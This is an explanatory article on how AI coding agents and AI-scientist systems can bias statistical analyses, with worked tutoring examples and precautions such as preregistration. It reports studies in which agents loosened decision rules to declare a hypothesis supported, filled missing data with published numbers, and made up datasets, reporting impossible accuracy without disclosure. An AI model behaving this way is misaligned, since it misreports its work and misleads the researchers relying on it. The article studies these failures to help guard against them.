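The legislators' tweets are a more serious case because all ten combinations gave the wrong sign, and a registered run on another model might well have done the same. The protocol stops a researcher from choosing a model and prompt based on their results, but it does not make the labels accurate. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, a combination that nobody had picked for its result still produced a false positive more than a quarter of the time.

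### Correcting the labels with a hand-labelled sample

A researcher can remove the bias itself by having people label a random sample of the texts and using it to estimate the model's errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with

Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g),

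where g is the model's label, or a prediction based on it, and Y is the human label. R is 1 for a text that a person has labelled and 0 for any other, and π is the probability that a text was selected for hand labelling.

Suppose the researcher hand-labels 200 randomly chosen essays from each tutoring group, so that π is 0.2. She should find about 4 missed essays in the tutored sample and 16 in the comparison sample. Dividing these counts by π multiplies them by five, which estimates the total number missed in each group, including those in essays that nobody checked. Adding 20 to the tutored group's 380 and 80 to the comparison group's 320 brings both back to 400. Prediction-powered inference, which other researchers developed at about the same time, uses the same idea. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such studies.

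The correction reduces precision because it depends on a small sample. In this example, it raises the standard error of the estimated benefit from 2.1 to about 3 percentage points. That is still better than using only the 400 hand labels, which would raise it to 4.9 points.

The advantage depends on how accurate the model is. When g is simply the model's label, the correction beats hand labels alone only if the model's error rate is below p(1 − p), where p is the true share of positive cases. If 40% of essays are supported, the limit is 24%. When Egami and colleagues classified bills in the US Congress, the correction reduced the typical error by 14% compared with hand labels alone, and by 31% after they gave the model five examples.

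For the legislators' tweets, the correction fixed the sign of the estimate, but adding the models' labels did not make it more precise. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hand-labelled a tenth of the tweets, the hand labels alone gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide. Adding corrected labels from the best model widened the interval to 0.30, and adding those from the worst widened it to 0.46. Combining three models brought the width back to about 0.25, so the researchers would have done just as well with the hand labels alone.

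Baumann and colleagues also found that correction reduced false positives to about the expected 5%, and one version did so with as few as 100 hand labels. But correction missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and model labels did. On average, using 1,000 hand labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that involved a model, though about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong.

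The guarantee also depends on how people produce the hand labels. They must label a random sample of the texts, drawn with probabilities the researcher knows, so she cannot check only the texts that look difficult or are easiest to code. Their labels must also be correct, and a teacher who knows which pupils had tutoring may label the texts incorrectly.

Thomas and colleagues point out that correction does not prevent p-hacking either. A researcher could correct the labels from ten models and report the most favourable result. She would have less to gain than with uncorrected labels, because all ten estimates would rely on the same hand-labelled texts.

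## Interpreting the results and stating the conclusion

After an assistant has run its regressions, the user's wishes can still change how it interprets the estimates, even when the numbers stay the same.

A decision rule specifies in advance which results will count as support. Suppose the school thinks tutoring is worth paying for only if it adds at least 2 points. It could call the programme worthwhile if the whole confidence interval lies above 2, not worthwhile if the whole interval lies below 2, and unproven otherwise. An interval from 0.2 to 5.8 would leave the programme unproven under this rule, but would count as support under the more common rule that the interval must exclude zero. Both rules are reasonable, so an assistant that sees the interval first can choose whichever rule gives the desired conclusion.

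### The same estimates, the opposite verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* describes the clearest test of this. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, used the immigration survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In each run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing anything, then carried it out and chose one of three verdicts on the hypothesis: support, lack of support, or not testable. Each agent did this 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with instructions that stated a belief that immigration reduces support. In a further 20 runs, the instructions were to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

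*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier version of the paper by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, divides each run into three layers. The design layer covers choices such as the sample, the measures and the model. The decision rule turns the estimates into an answer, and the verdict is the answer the agent actually writes down. A prompt can affect one layer without changing the others.

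The table shows what share of a run's models produced each kind of result, on average, and how many runs ended with the conclusion that the hypothesis was supported. Negative estimates favour the hypothesis.

| Agent | Instructions | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive | Verdict of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 77.5% | 3.8% | 2 of 20 |
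| Claude Code | Stated belief | 18.6% | 74.9% | 6.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Seek support | 26.0% | 69.7% | 4.3% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Stated belief | 26.5% | 63.9% | 9.7% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex | Seek support | 24.7% | 70.3% | 5.0% | 5 of 20 |

The instruction to seek support raised Claude Code's rate of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, although about 70% of its statistical models still showed no significant effect. Codex's rate rose only from 15% to 25%, which could easily be chance with so few runs.

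These percentages cover every model that a run fitted, not just the ones its conclusion relied on. With neutral instructions, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, of which roughly ten were significantly negative. A run could therefore reach a verdict of support by reporting only those ten. Some of what Alizadeh and colleagues call a failure of interpretation may instead be selective reporting. Only someone who compares the conclusion with the full set of results would notice either problem.

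The instruction to seek support may have influenced Codex slightly more than its verdicts suggest. With that instruction, its share of significantly positive estimates, which run contrary to the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, but a search for support would also tend to produce fewer contrary results. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data do not establish whether the instruction had an effect.

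The verdict counts come from hand coding, and an automated search of the text gave very different results. By that search, the neutral runs that ended in support produced 61% of Claude Code's models, which is impossible if only two of the 20 runs ended in support. The hand coding is probably right, because each run had to choose from three listed verdicts, and a keyword search can easily go wrong when the hypothesis is itself about public support.

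The result comes from one research question and one wording of the instruction, and only one of the two agents showed the effect clearly. It is also little evidence of whether AI agents are worse than people in this respect, because nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction.

### Missing rules and ignored rules

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. The task listed 11 things a plan had to specify, from the target population to the sensitivity analyses, but not a decision rule. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included one anyway. A typical rule required at least four of the six policy questions to show a significantly negative effect. When Claude Code was told to seek support, only eight plans included a rule.

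Without a rule, Claude Code could call mixed results supportive. It did so in at least 10 of 12 such runs when told to seek support, compared with two of nine under neutral instructions.

But missing rules can explain only a small part of the change. Under neutral instructions, two of the nine runs without a rule reached a verdict of support, and none of the 11 runs with a rule did. If the instruction had only increased the number of runs without a rule from nine to 12, and these rates had stayed the same, there would have been fewer than three supportive verdicts. There were 18, of which 10 to 12 came from runs without a rule and the other six to eight came from the eight runs with one.

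Having a rule in the plan gave little protection against bias. Ten conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under neutral instructions, but only two did under the instruction to seek support. Eight runs under that instruction had a rule in the plan, so at least six of them ended in a conclusion that didn't quote it.

Alizadeh and colleagues found three runs in which the AI assistant openly loosened its standard. In one, it treated a p-value of 0.10 as evidence for the hypothesis. In another, it had planned to rely on a combined index of all six policy questions, but when the index gave no significant result, it switched to counting how many estimates were negative. In the third, it introduced a new rule in its conclusion and declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction.

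Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, but that count means little because we don't know how strongly the estimates are correlated. If immigration had no effect and the estimates were independent, at least 16 would be negative only about 0.07% of the time. Estimates from the same survey tend to err in the same direction, though, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.9, that figure would be about 36%.

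Codex changed its rules in a different way. None of its neutral plans had a section on a decision rule, but three did when it was told to seek support. It also accepted either of two results as support, such as a significantly negative effect of the immigrant stock or of the flow, in one neutral run and in five runs with instructions to seek support. If immigration has no effect, a rule like this can nearly double the chance of falsely finding support, from 2.5% to almost 5%, without changing the significance threshold. An explicit rule is therefore useful only if it is also strict enough.

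### Why a stated belief had so little effect

The stated belief barely moved the estimates. Both agents' average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about verdicts. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two to five, but with 20 runs in each group, the true change could be anything from a small fall to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points.

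Individual runs show how a belief could affect the wording of a conclusion. In one run, Claude Code wrote in its plan that it expected the hypothesis to be supported and would use a test more capable of detecting an effect. It formally concluded that the hypothesis was not supported, but still noted that 16 of 20 estimates were negative. In another run, the assistant required only a significant result on the combined index and the expected sign on four policy questions. It concluded that the hypothesis was supported, with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

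The persona experiment by Miao and colleagues used the same survey and found that stated beliefs did change the estimates. The two experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every model a run fitted, which hides any bias in the choice of a final result, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one result each analyst picked from 100. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the camps' average estimates already differed before the analysts made their choice.

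Repeated search is probably more important. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote their plans before they saw any results, under instructions to follow the plan exactly and not to tune the results. The analysts in the persona experiment reacted to their earlier results in each later round, and the two camps barely differed in the first round. Both experiments therefore indicate that a belief does little before an analyst has seen any estimates. Claude Code went well beyond its written plans, so it had some room to react to results, but it had no quota to fill and no repeated reminder of its belief.

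Miao and colleagues also used older models (Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) than Alizadeh and colleagues (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5), and newer models may be better at ignoring an assigned belief. Running the same models through both procedures would show how much this matters. Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with neutral instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues also told their agents in the task description that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made the agents more cautious.

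Newer models can still be influenced by their own beliefs. Besides the medical records described earlier, Yang gave four models election data and a military forecasting problem under different labels. In the election data, manipulation actually accounted for about 0.9 percentage points of the winning margin, and the models had to determine whether it accounted for more than 0.5. The forecasting problem combined historical cases, expert assessments and simulations. The models had to determine whether the probability that an attack would succeed was above 0.5, and the true probability was 0.58.

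In both tasks, as with the medical records, the models answered yes most often when the label named a case they already considered likely. For example, they were more likely to find manipulation in an election labeled Venezuelan than in one labeled American. Their estimates shifted in the same direction as their verdicts.

### Harsh criticism can also distort a result

A researcher who worries about flattery might ask the assistant to tear her results apart. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, tested this along with the opposite request. They gave a model written summaries of statistical results and asked it to explain them, so it could not change any estimates. Each of four summaries had a different correct interpretation:

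- a real effect;
- an apparent difference that disappeared after adjusting for the length of the responses being compared, which was therefore a confounder;
- a well-powered null, from a study large enough to rule out all but tiny effects;
- an underpowered null, from a study too small to tell whether there was an effect.

In the neutral request, Balani and Panda asked the model for a balanced description, and in another they asked for complete honesty. In the third, they told it to be "as brutally critical as possible" and look only for weaknesses, and in the last, to make the strongest case that the findings were meaningful. They collected 30 responses for each combination of request and summary, 480 in total. A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation and judged whether its factual conclusion was wrong. The table shows how often it judged the conclusion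 wrong.

| Pattern in the results | Neutral | Honest | Harshly critical | Seeks significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Confounded difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-powered null | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Underpowered null | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When told to criticise the real effect, the model argued that it might not be trustworthy, though it did not deny that the effect appeared in the data. It cited the sample size, the similarity of the effect across tasks, and the use of one model both to produce and to score the responses under study. Some of these could be fair concerns in a real study, but the model's mistake was to treat a list of possible weaknesses as a reason to doubt a strong and consistent result.

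The same could happen with tutoring. If the school tested 1,000 pupils in each group and found a 3-point benefit, the interval would run from about 2.1 to 3.9. A critic could correctly say that the study covered only one school and one test, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere but is no reason to think that tutoring failed in this school. Cancelling the programme because of that criticism would be as serious a mistake as funding one that does nothing.

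The request told the model to ignore anything favourable, so a list of weaknesses is a legitimate answer. The list becomes misleading when the user takes it as an overall assessment, which is easy to do if the response ends with a general conclusion.

Most of the responses counted in the 100% figure declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample, but they wrongly called the result a clean or credible null. The study could not distinguish an absent effect from one it had missed. This error did not give the user the positive finding they had asked for, so the 100% figure does not measure how often the model invented one. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that presented a result more positively than the evidence allowed.

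Balani and Panda say that factual errors were concentrated in the two cells with error rates of 97% and 100%. Their summary does not mention the 70% error rate when the model harshly criticised the underpowered null result. The percentages imply about 88 wrong responses in total, with 59 from the two cells they highlight and 21 from this one. Harsh criticism of a small study can presumably turn an inconclusive result into a claim that there is no effect.

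No response got the confounded result wrong, which Balani and Panda interpret as protection against pressure. But harsh criticism could hardly have caused an error, because the correct interpretation was that the finding did not hold up. The pressure worked against that interpretation only in the 30 responses where significance was sought. The summary also stated that the result had failed its robustness check, so the model only had to repeat this.

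Another weakness of the experiment is that it used only one summary for each pattern, so the 30 responses in a cell show how consistently the model reacted to that text, not how it would react to other studies with the same pattern. Balani and Panda also do not name the model they tested or the model that judged its responses, and they do not report checking those judgments against the judgments of human readers.

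The judge also seems to have applied its instructions inconsistently. It was supposed to mark a "tone-only" shift when the wording had become more positive or negative but the conclusion was still correct, yet it marked one in every response in the cell with 97% wrong conclusions. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the contrast between 0% and 97% is too large to be explained by occasional errors.

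### When the data cannot give an answer

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the available data cannot answer the question. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested whether agents would still say so under pressure to match a published result. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, contains 221 tasks based on 54 papers. In most tasks, the requested result can be reproduced from the supplied data and code. In ten, the necessary data are missing and the correct answer is "No Data".

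In the confirmatory version, the agents also received the original paper. The prompt presented the exercise as a way of reporting uncertainty, then told them to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex's overall accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, but its score on tasks that required recognising missing data fell from 90% to 60%. It filled the gaps with plausible numbers from the paper. A user who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the prompt had made Codex more reliable.

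These two comparisons use different baselines. The 62.1% comes from runs without the published paper and the 90% from runs with it. When Codex had the paper but no pressure to match it, its overall accuracy was 65.4%, so the prompt alone raised accuracy by about 9 points rather than 12.

The choice of baseline matters even more for Claude Code. The paper reports that Claude Code's score on the tasks with missing data fell from 100% to 70%, but access to the expected answer in the published paper was enough to lower it to 63.3% without any confirmatory prompt. The prompt therefore did not cause that fall. All of these scores come from three attempts at the same ten tasks, so Codex's drop from 90% to 60% amounts to nine answers out of 30.

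The same problem could arise when a researcher uploads an earlier paper along with her data. If a variable is missing from the data, the assistant may supply the published value instead of reporting the gap. The number will look right because it matches the paper, but it provides no new evidence.

### Signs in the wording

A reader can find some of these problems by comparing the conclusion with the estimates. The most common is probably a non-significant result presented as proof that there is no effect. Suppose a school tests tutoring on 12 pupils per group and finds a benefit of 1 point, with a confidence interval from about −7 to 9. Tutoring might be very helpful or very harmful, so the school can say that it found no significant benefit, but not that tutoring doesn't work. With 2,000 pupils per group and an estimate of 0.1, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.7, and the school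 could fairly say that any benefit is too small to matter. Both results have p-values above 0.05, so the reader needs the width of the interval to tell them apart.

Verbs such as "raises", "reduces" and "leads to" mean that one thing causes another. "Tutoring raised scores" is a reasonable description of a randomised trial with a clear benefit. If the pupils volunteered for tutoring, the data directly support only "tutored pupils scored higher". An assistant may use the causal verb because it was in the user's question. In the immigration task, for example, the hypothesis was that immigration "reduces" support, but the evidence came from surveys and national statistics.

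The reader should look for the decision rule and check that the conclusion follows it. Phrases such as "on balance" or "most estimates point in the expected direction" may mean the assistant chose a rule after seeing the results. If the plan named one main outcome and the conclusion relies on another, the report should give the reason.

Caveats are harder to judge, because both too many and too few can mislead. In Balani and Panda's experiment, harsh criticism of the real effect contained an average of 9.6 hedging words, compared with 4.6 in the neutral description. For the underpowered null, the neutral description had 6.8, while the requests for honesty and for significance both produced 1.6. Yet the judge found errors in 13% of the responses to the honesty request and 100% of those to the significance request, so counting hedges is not enough. A better check is whether each caveat would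 still be there if the result had gone the other way. If a report describes the test scores as unreliable where tutoring shows no benefit, it should include the same caveat where those scores show a gain.

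## What cheap analysis does to reproducibility

A slanted analysis of a tutoring programme misleads one school. When thousands of researchers can each run hundreds of analyses for a few dollars, slanted ones can also lower the share of published findings that are true.

### Three meanings of reproducibility

A result is computationally reproducible if the same code gives the same numbers on the same data. It is robust if other defensible specifications lead to the same conclusion, and it replicates if the effect appears again in new data.

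In the earlier tutoring example, the benefit became significant only when the school left out five absentees. Anyone who reruns the school's code will get the same significant result, because the code leaves those pupils out. The result is no longer significant if they are put back. If tutoring truly adds only 1 point, a second study of the same size has about an 11% chance of finding a significant benefit. If tutoring adds nothing, the chance is 2.5%.

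Trying other specifications removes only part of the luck behind a selected result, because every specification uses the same pupils. A false finding is much less likely to survive a replication with new pupils, but a replication can't reveal a flaw that both studies share. For example, two schools that tutor volunteers may both find a benefit only because keen pupils volunteer and would do better anyway.

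Even computational reproducibility depends on using the same software. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a guide to the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter, describes how Cunningham ran one difference-in-differences method in six software packages, with the same data and specifications. The estimates ranged from 0.0 to 2.38 because the packages handled the control variables differently. An analyst could therefore pick the package that gave the result they wanted.

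*statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* reports that psychology studies with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time. That figure may not apply to AI analysts. If an AI analyst runs 100 independent tests and there are no real effects, it has a 39% chance of getting at least one p-value that small.

### From one study to a literature

The share of significant findings that are true is

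πW / (πW + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, W is the power and α is the false positive rate.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power. They will detect 80 real effects. With a false positive rate of 5%, they will also report 45 false effects, so 64% of their significant findings will be true. If searching through specifications raises the false positive rate to 30%, they will report 270 false effects, and only 23% of their significant findings will be true. Simmons and colleagues got a rate of roughly 30% by combining three common kinds of flexibility in collecting and analyzing data.

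The result depends heavily on how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with:

| Hypotheses that are true | Findings that are true, 5% false positives | Findings that are true, 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 10% | 64% | 23% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |

Easier analysis lowers these percentages if it leads researchers to try more analyses per paper, or to test ideas that were previously too unlikely to be worth the effort. Publishing twice as many papers would not change any of the percentages on its own.

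The calculation assumes that searching does not help researchers detect real effects, which is too pessimistic. But even if searching raised power to 100%, the share of significant findings that are true would rise only from 23% to 27%. The calculation also assumes that everyone searches equally hard. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 20% had adopted coding agents. If only a fifth of researchers had a false positive rate of 30% and the rest stayed at 5%, the average would be 10%, and 47% of significant findings would be true. This is only an illustration, since many people who use agents do not p-hack and many who p-hack do not use agents.

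Given these shares, if each replication had 80% power, about 52% of significant findings would replicate in the literature with a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 20% in the one with a 30% rate.

### Research run by AI-scientist systems

AI-scientist systems carry out a whole research project, from the hypothesis to the written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that do machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The task was to develop a program that classified sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers invented the task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data.

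Machine-learning researchers normally fit a program on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use a separate test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version works. Picking the version with the best test score is a form of p-hacking. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five candidate projects from each of 20 research runs and ranked them by performance. They swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and vice versa. Each system chose 200 times from the original candidates and 200 times from the altered ones.

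| System and candidate | Chosen with original scores | Chosen with swapped test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, especially The AI Scientist v2. The experiment does not measure how much this inflated the published results, though in this case it was probably only a little. If five equally good programs each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of their scores would be, on average, about half a point too high with 10,000 test examples and nearly 5 points too high with 100.

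A more damaging fault appeared when Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which limited the achievable accuracy to about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had used a subset of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. A reader could rerun the code and get the same accuracy, even though it was not achievable on the mislabelled test set.

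Other choices were arbitrary rather than self-serving. Given two equally valid measures of accuracy, neither system favoured the one that made its results look better. When choosing among 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 leaned toward easy datasets only when it could see the best scores that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each one. The easiest group made up 47% of its choices with those scores visible and 18% without them.

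Luo and colleagues also asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect such faults in a set of projects, half of which contained one. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and logs. The logs matter because they record the attempts the system abandoned. All these models are out of date, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

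### The 651 agent-written economics papers

The largest collection of agent-written social science comes from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the Social Catalyst Lab in Zurich. Its agents use real data to write complete papers on the effects of public policies without human guidance, as Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes. In March 2026 Cunningham extracted all 651 papers then available, had GPT-4o classify their methods and results, and looked for signs of p-hacking.

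Cunningham used a common test for p-hacking. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, too many results should fall just past the threshold, where the estimate is about twice its standard error. He found such a cluster and reported that the agents appeared to p-hack.

He withdrew the claim three days later, according to Personal Learnings, after a reader's question led him to find an error. He had divided the rounded estimates in the papers by their rounded standard errors. An estimate printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a ratio of exactly 2, but the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. When he dropped the ratios of exactly 2, his measure of clustering fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no clustering.

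Rounding had already misled researchers studying human authors. *Methods Matter*, a 2020 study by Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, reported signs of p-hacking in economics papers. A published comment on the study found that adjusting for rounding removed the statistical evidence of p-hacking for difference-in-differences, the method most of the agents used.

The corrected result does not rule out p-hacking in the agents' papers. *Falsely Reassuring* (Simonsohn, 2015) warns against taking comfort from analyses that include every p-value in a literature. Many of those p-values come from control variables or side checks that nobody needed to be significant, and they can hide a cluster among the p-values for the main findings.

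The test may also work poorly on AI analysts. A person who stops at the first significant result will often report a p-value just below 0.05. A program that runs 100 independent tests on noise and reports the best one will usually report a p-value below 0.01, and only about 1% of the time one between 0.04 and 0.05, so its results would not cluster near the threshold.

A later experiment gave some agents a reason to expect a particular result. Cunningham (2026), in *Claude Code 45*, had 300 Claude agents estimate how minimum wages affect employment in American states. A third of them read a summary of research that found job losses, a third read one that found no effect, and a third read neither. In the first half, all agents had to use a method that compares states that raised their minimum wage with those that did not. The three groups' estimates were distributed similarly, although the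 average was somewhat lower among agents that had read about job losses.

In the second half, the agents could also choose an older regression method. Agents that had read about job losses chose it about 24 percentage points more often than the others and reported more negative effects. The older method let them use longer periods, which included federal minimum wage increases, and measure the size of each increase instead of just whether one had occurred. Cunningham does not know why this group favoured it, since the papers summarised for the no-effect group had used it too. With 50 agents in each group, the margin of error on the 24-point difference is up to about 20 points. Still, the contrast between the two halves suggests that fixing the method in advance limited the summaries' influence.

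### Formulaic papers on open health data

Every two years, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 Americans, and anyone can download the results. The most recent release contains over 700 variables. A researcher can pair almost any two of them, such as vitamin D and depression, and write a paper about the association.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that linked a single factor to a health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

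Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to some factor, and none corrected for the other 27 tests. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28, 13 of the associations remained significant. That number depends heavily on the method of correction. They used the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries no matter how the tests are related. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method would have kept all 28, because every published p-value was below 0.05. Here, the stricter method has the same effect as using Benjamini–Hochberg and assuming about 110 tests instead of 28. With over 700 variables available, 110 is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows how many tests were really run.

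The p-values are another warning sign, because 13 of the 28 lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If all the effects were real and the studies had 80% power, only about 15% of significant results, or four of the 28, would fall in that range. Weak effects, selective reporting or both could explain the difference.

Suchak and colleagues also examined 14 papers on a blood measure of inflammation. Ten used only some of the available years of data. Two papers linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the necessary data from 1999 onward. An analyst with ten survey rounds can choose among 55 unbroken periods. Some omissions may have had good reasons, such as a control variable that the survey did not collect every year.

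A follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health databases. Nine of the databases had far more papers than earlier trends predicted, along with more formulaic titles. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,577 more than forecast. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers on these databases tripled, while the number on genomics grew 1.4-fold.

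Neither study measured how much AI contributed or checked whether authors had used a language model. The inference that AI played a part rests on timing, repetitive titles and the ease of automating such work. Spick and colleagues say they cannot distinguish paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts, from individuals working with a language model. The 11,577 extra papers are not all false or worthless, and some of the growth may come from new data releases.

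The timing also points to other causes. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so it can hardly explain the jump from about four NHANES papers a year to 33 in 2022, though AI may have sped up growth that was already under way. Software that downloads and prepares the survey data already existed. Before 2021, two of the 25 papers had a main author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published from 2021 onward, and Suchak and colleagues suggest that publishing incentives there may have contributed.

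### The case for cheap checking

Faster, easier analysis also helps people who want to check a finding. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that a large replication project, which used to take years, could become one graduate student's summer project. Agents can already rerun much published code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave them the harder task of rewriting the analysis code for 48 social science papers. The three best agents got estimates with the same sign as the original over 85% of the time, and within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time.

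Human checkers had already confirmed that these 48 papers were reproducible, so the mismatches probably reflect mistakes by the agents or gaps in the papers' descriptions. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show that a paper is wrong. Suppose 10% of published papers contain a serious error, and an agent flags all of them but also 30% of the sound ones. Only 27% of the flagged papers would contain a serious error. Someone would still have to examine each flagged paper, although that is less work than checking the whole literature.

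Authors can also search for robustness checks that support their finding. Suppose each alternative specification has a 30% chance of agreeing with a false finding, independently of the others. Five checks chosen in advance would have a 0.2% chance of all agreeing. An author who runs 20 checks has a 76% chance of finding at least five that agree, and can report just those. The blog post *editorial screening when science is cheap* summarises a model in which searching through specifications has become about 170 times cheaper, so a handful of robustness checks no longer screens out false findings. Robustness checks therefore help most when someone other than the author chooses them.

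An agent also doesn't need tenure or a publication in a prestigious journal, so it could report a null result without losing anything. Cunningham describes the agent-written policy papers as cautious and honest about what they find. But the person who assigns the work may still have a career to think about. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested favoured good test scores even with no one's career at stake, because they ranked their own projects partly by results.

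A check can also miss errors if it uses the same model as the original analysis. Personal Learnings describes a different experiment in which Cunningham had 15 agents analyse the same Brazilian data. They agreed on every structural choice, such as the comparison group, and differed only in which control variables they included. If one of those shared choices had been wrong, comparing the 15 analyses would not have revealed it.

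### Data that could settle the question

Publication counts would reflect both more papers and more automated checks, but they can't show whether the literature is becoming more reliable. The most direct evidence would come from comparing replication rates for randomly chosen findings from researchers with and without AI agents. If the true rates were 52% and 20%, as in the calculation above, about 35 findings from each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. A smaller difference would require many more.

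Researchers would need to record their use of AI as they worked. Inferring AI use later from the style of their papers can mislead, because people who write more papers have more chances to be flagged as AI users. An analyst could mistake their existing productivity for an effect of AI. The fairest comparison would be to give agents to some research teams at random and count every analysis each team ran, published or not.

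NHANES data would allow an easier test. The survey released its 2021–2023 data in September 2024, too late for nearly all of the 341 papers to use. Someone could run each paper's published analysis, unchanged, on the new participants. They should compare the estimates rather than check for significance, since a single survey round may be too small to make every real association significant. If results from 2023 and 2024 papers replicated less well than those from earlier papers on similar topics, that would suggest that the boom had lowered reliability. To tell whether AI was responsible, they would still need to know which authors had used it.

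## Precautions before and during the analysis

Many of these distortions are easier to prevent than to detect in a finished paper. Suppose the school runs a new trial, randomly assigning 100 of 200 pupils to tutoring and recording maths scores, reading scores and attendance at the end of the year. A teacher who hopes that tutoring works will have an AI analyst examine the data. She can take eight precautions, some of which researchers have tested on AI analysts and others of which are based on theory or experience with human analysts.

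### Step 1: Fix the plan before the assistant sees the outcomes

The teacher first writes down her estimand, the average difference in maths scores between pupils assigned to tutoring and the rest. Pupils who skip their sessions still count in the tutoring group. Her primary specification is a regression of the maths score on the assigned group and last year's mark, using all 200 pupils. Under her decision rule, she will conclude that tutoring raised maths scores only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero. Reading and attendance are secondary outcomes, and their results cannot change that conclusion.

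A researcher who can choose among three unrelated outcomes after seeing the results has a 14% chance of at least one false positive, but choosing one outcome beforehand keeps the chance at 5%. Choosing the control variable beforehand also helps. If students' marks from last year have a correlation of 0.7 with their new scores, controlling for those marks cuts the standard error from 1.4 points to about 1, which raises the power to detect a 3-point benefit from 56% to 84%.

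She can preregister this plan, or submit it to a journal as a Registered Report. Reviewers then assess the plan before the researcher collects data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. *Preregistration in practice* cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, against 96% of papers without preregistration. Some of that gap may exist because researchers use the format for riskier hypotheses.

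Human researchers often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality*, an assessment of early preregistered studies, found 14 that reported unplanned analyses, but only three disclosed that all of those analyses were unplanned. Some departures are justified, because a plan can be statistically flawed, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out. A researcher who finds a flaw should change the plan and disclose the change.

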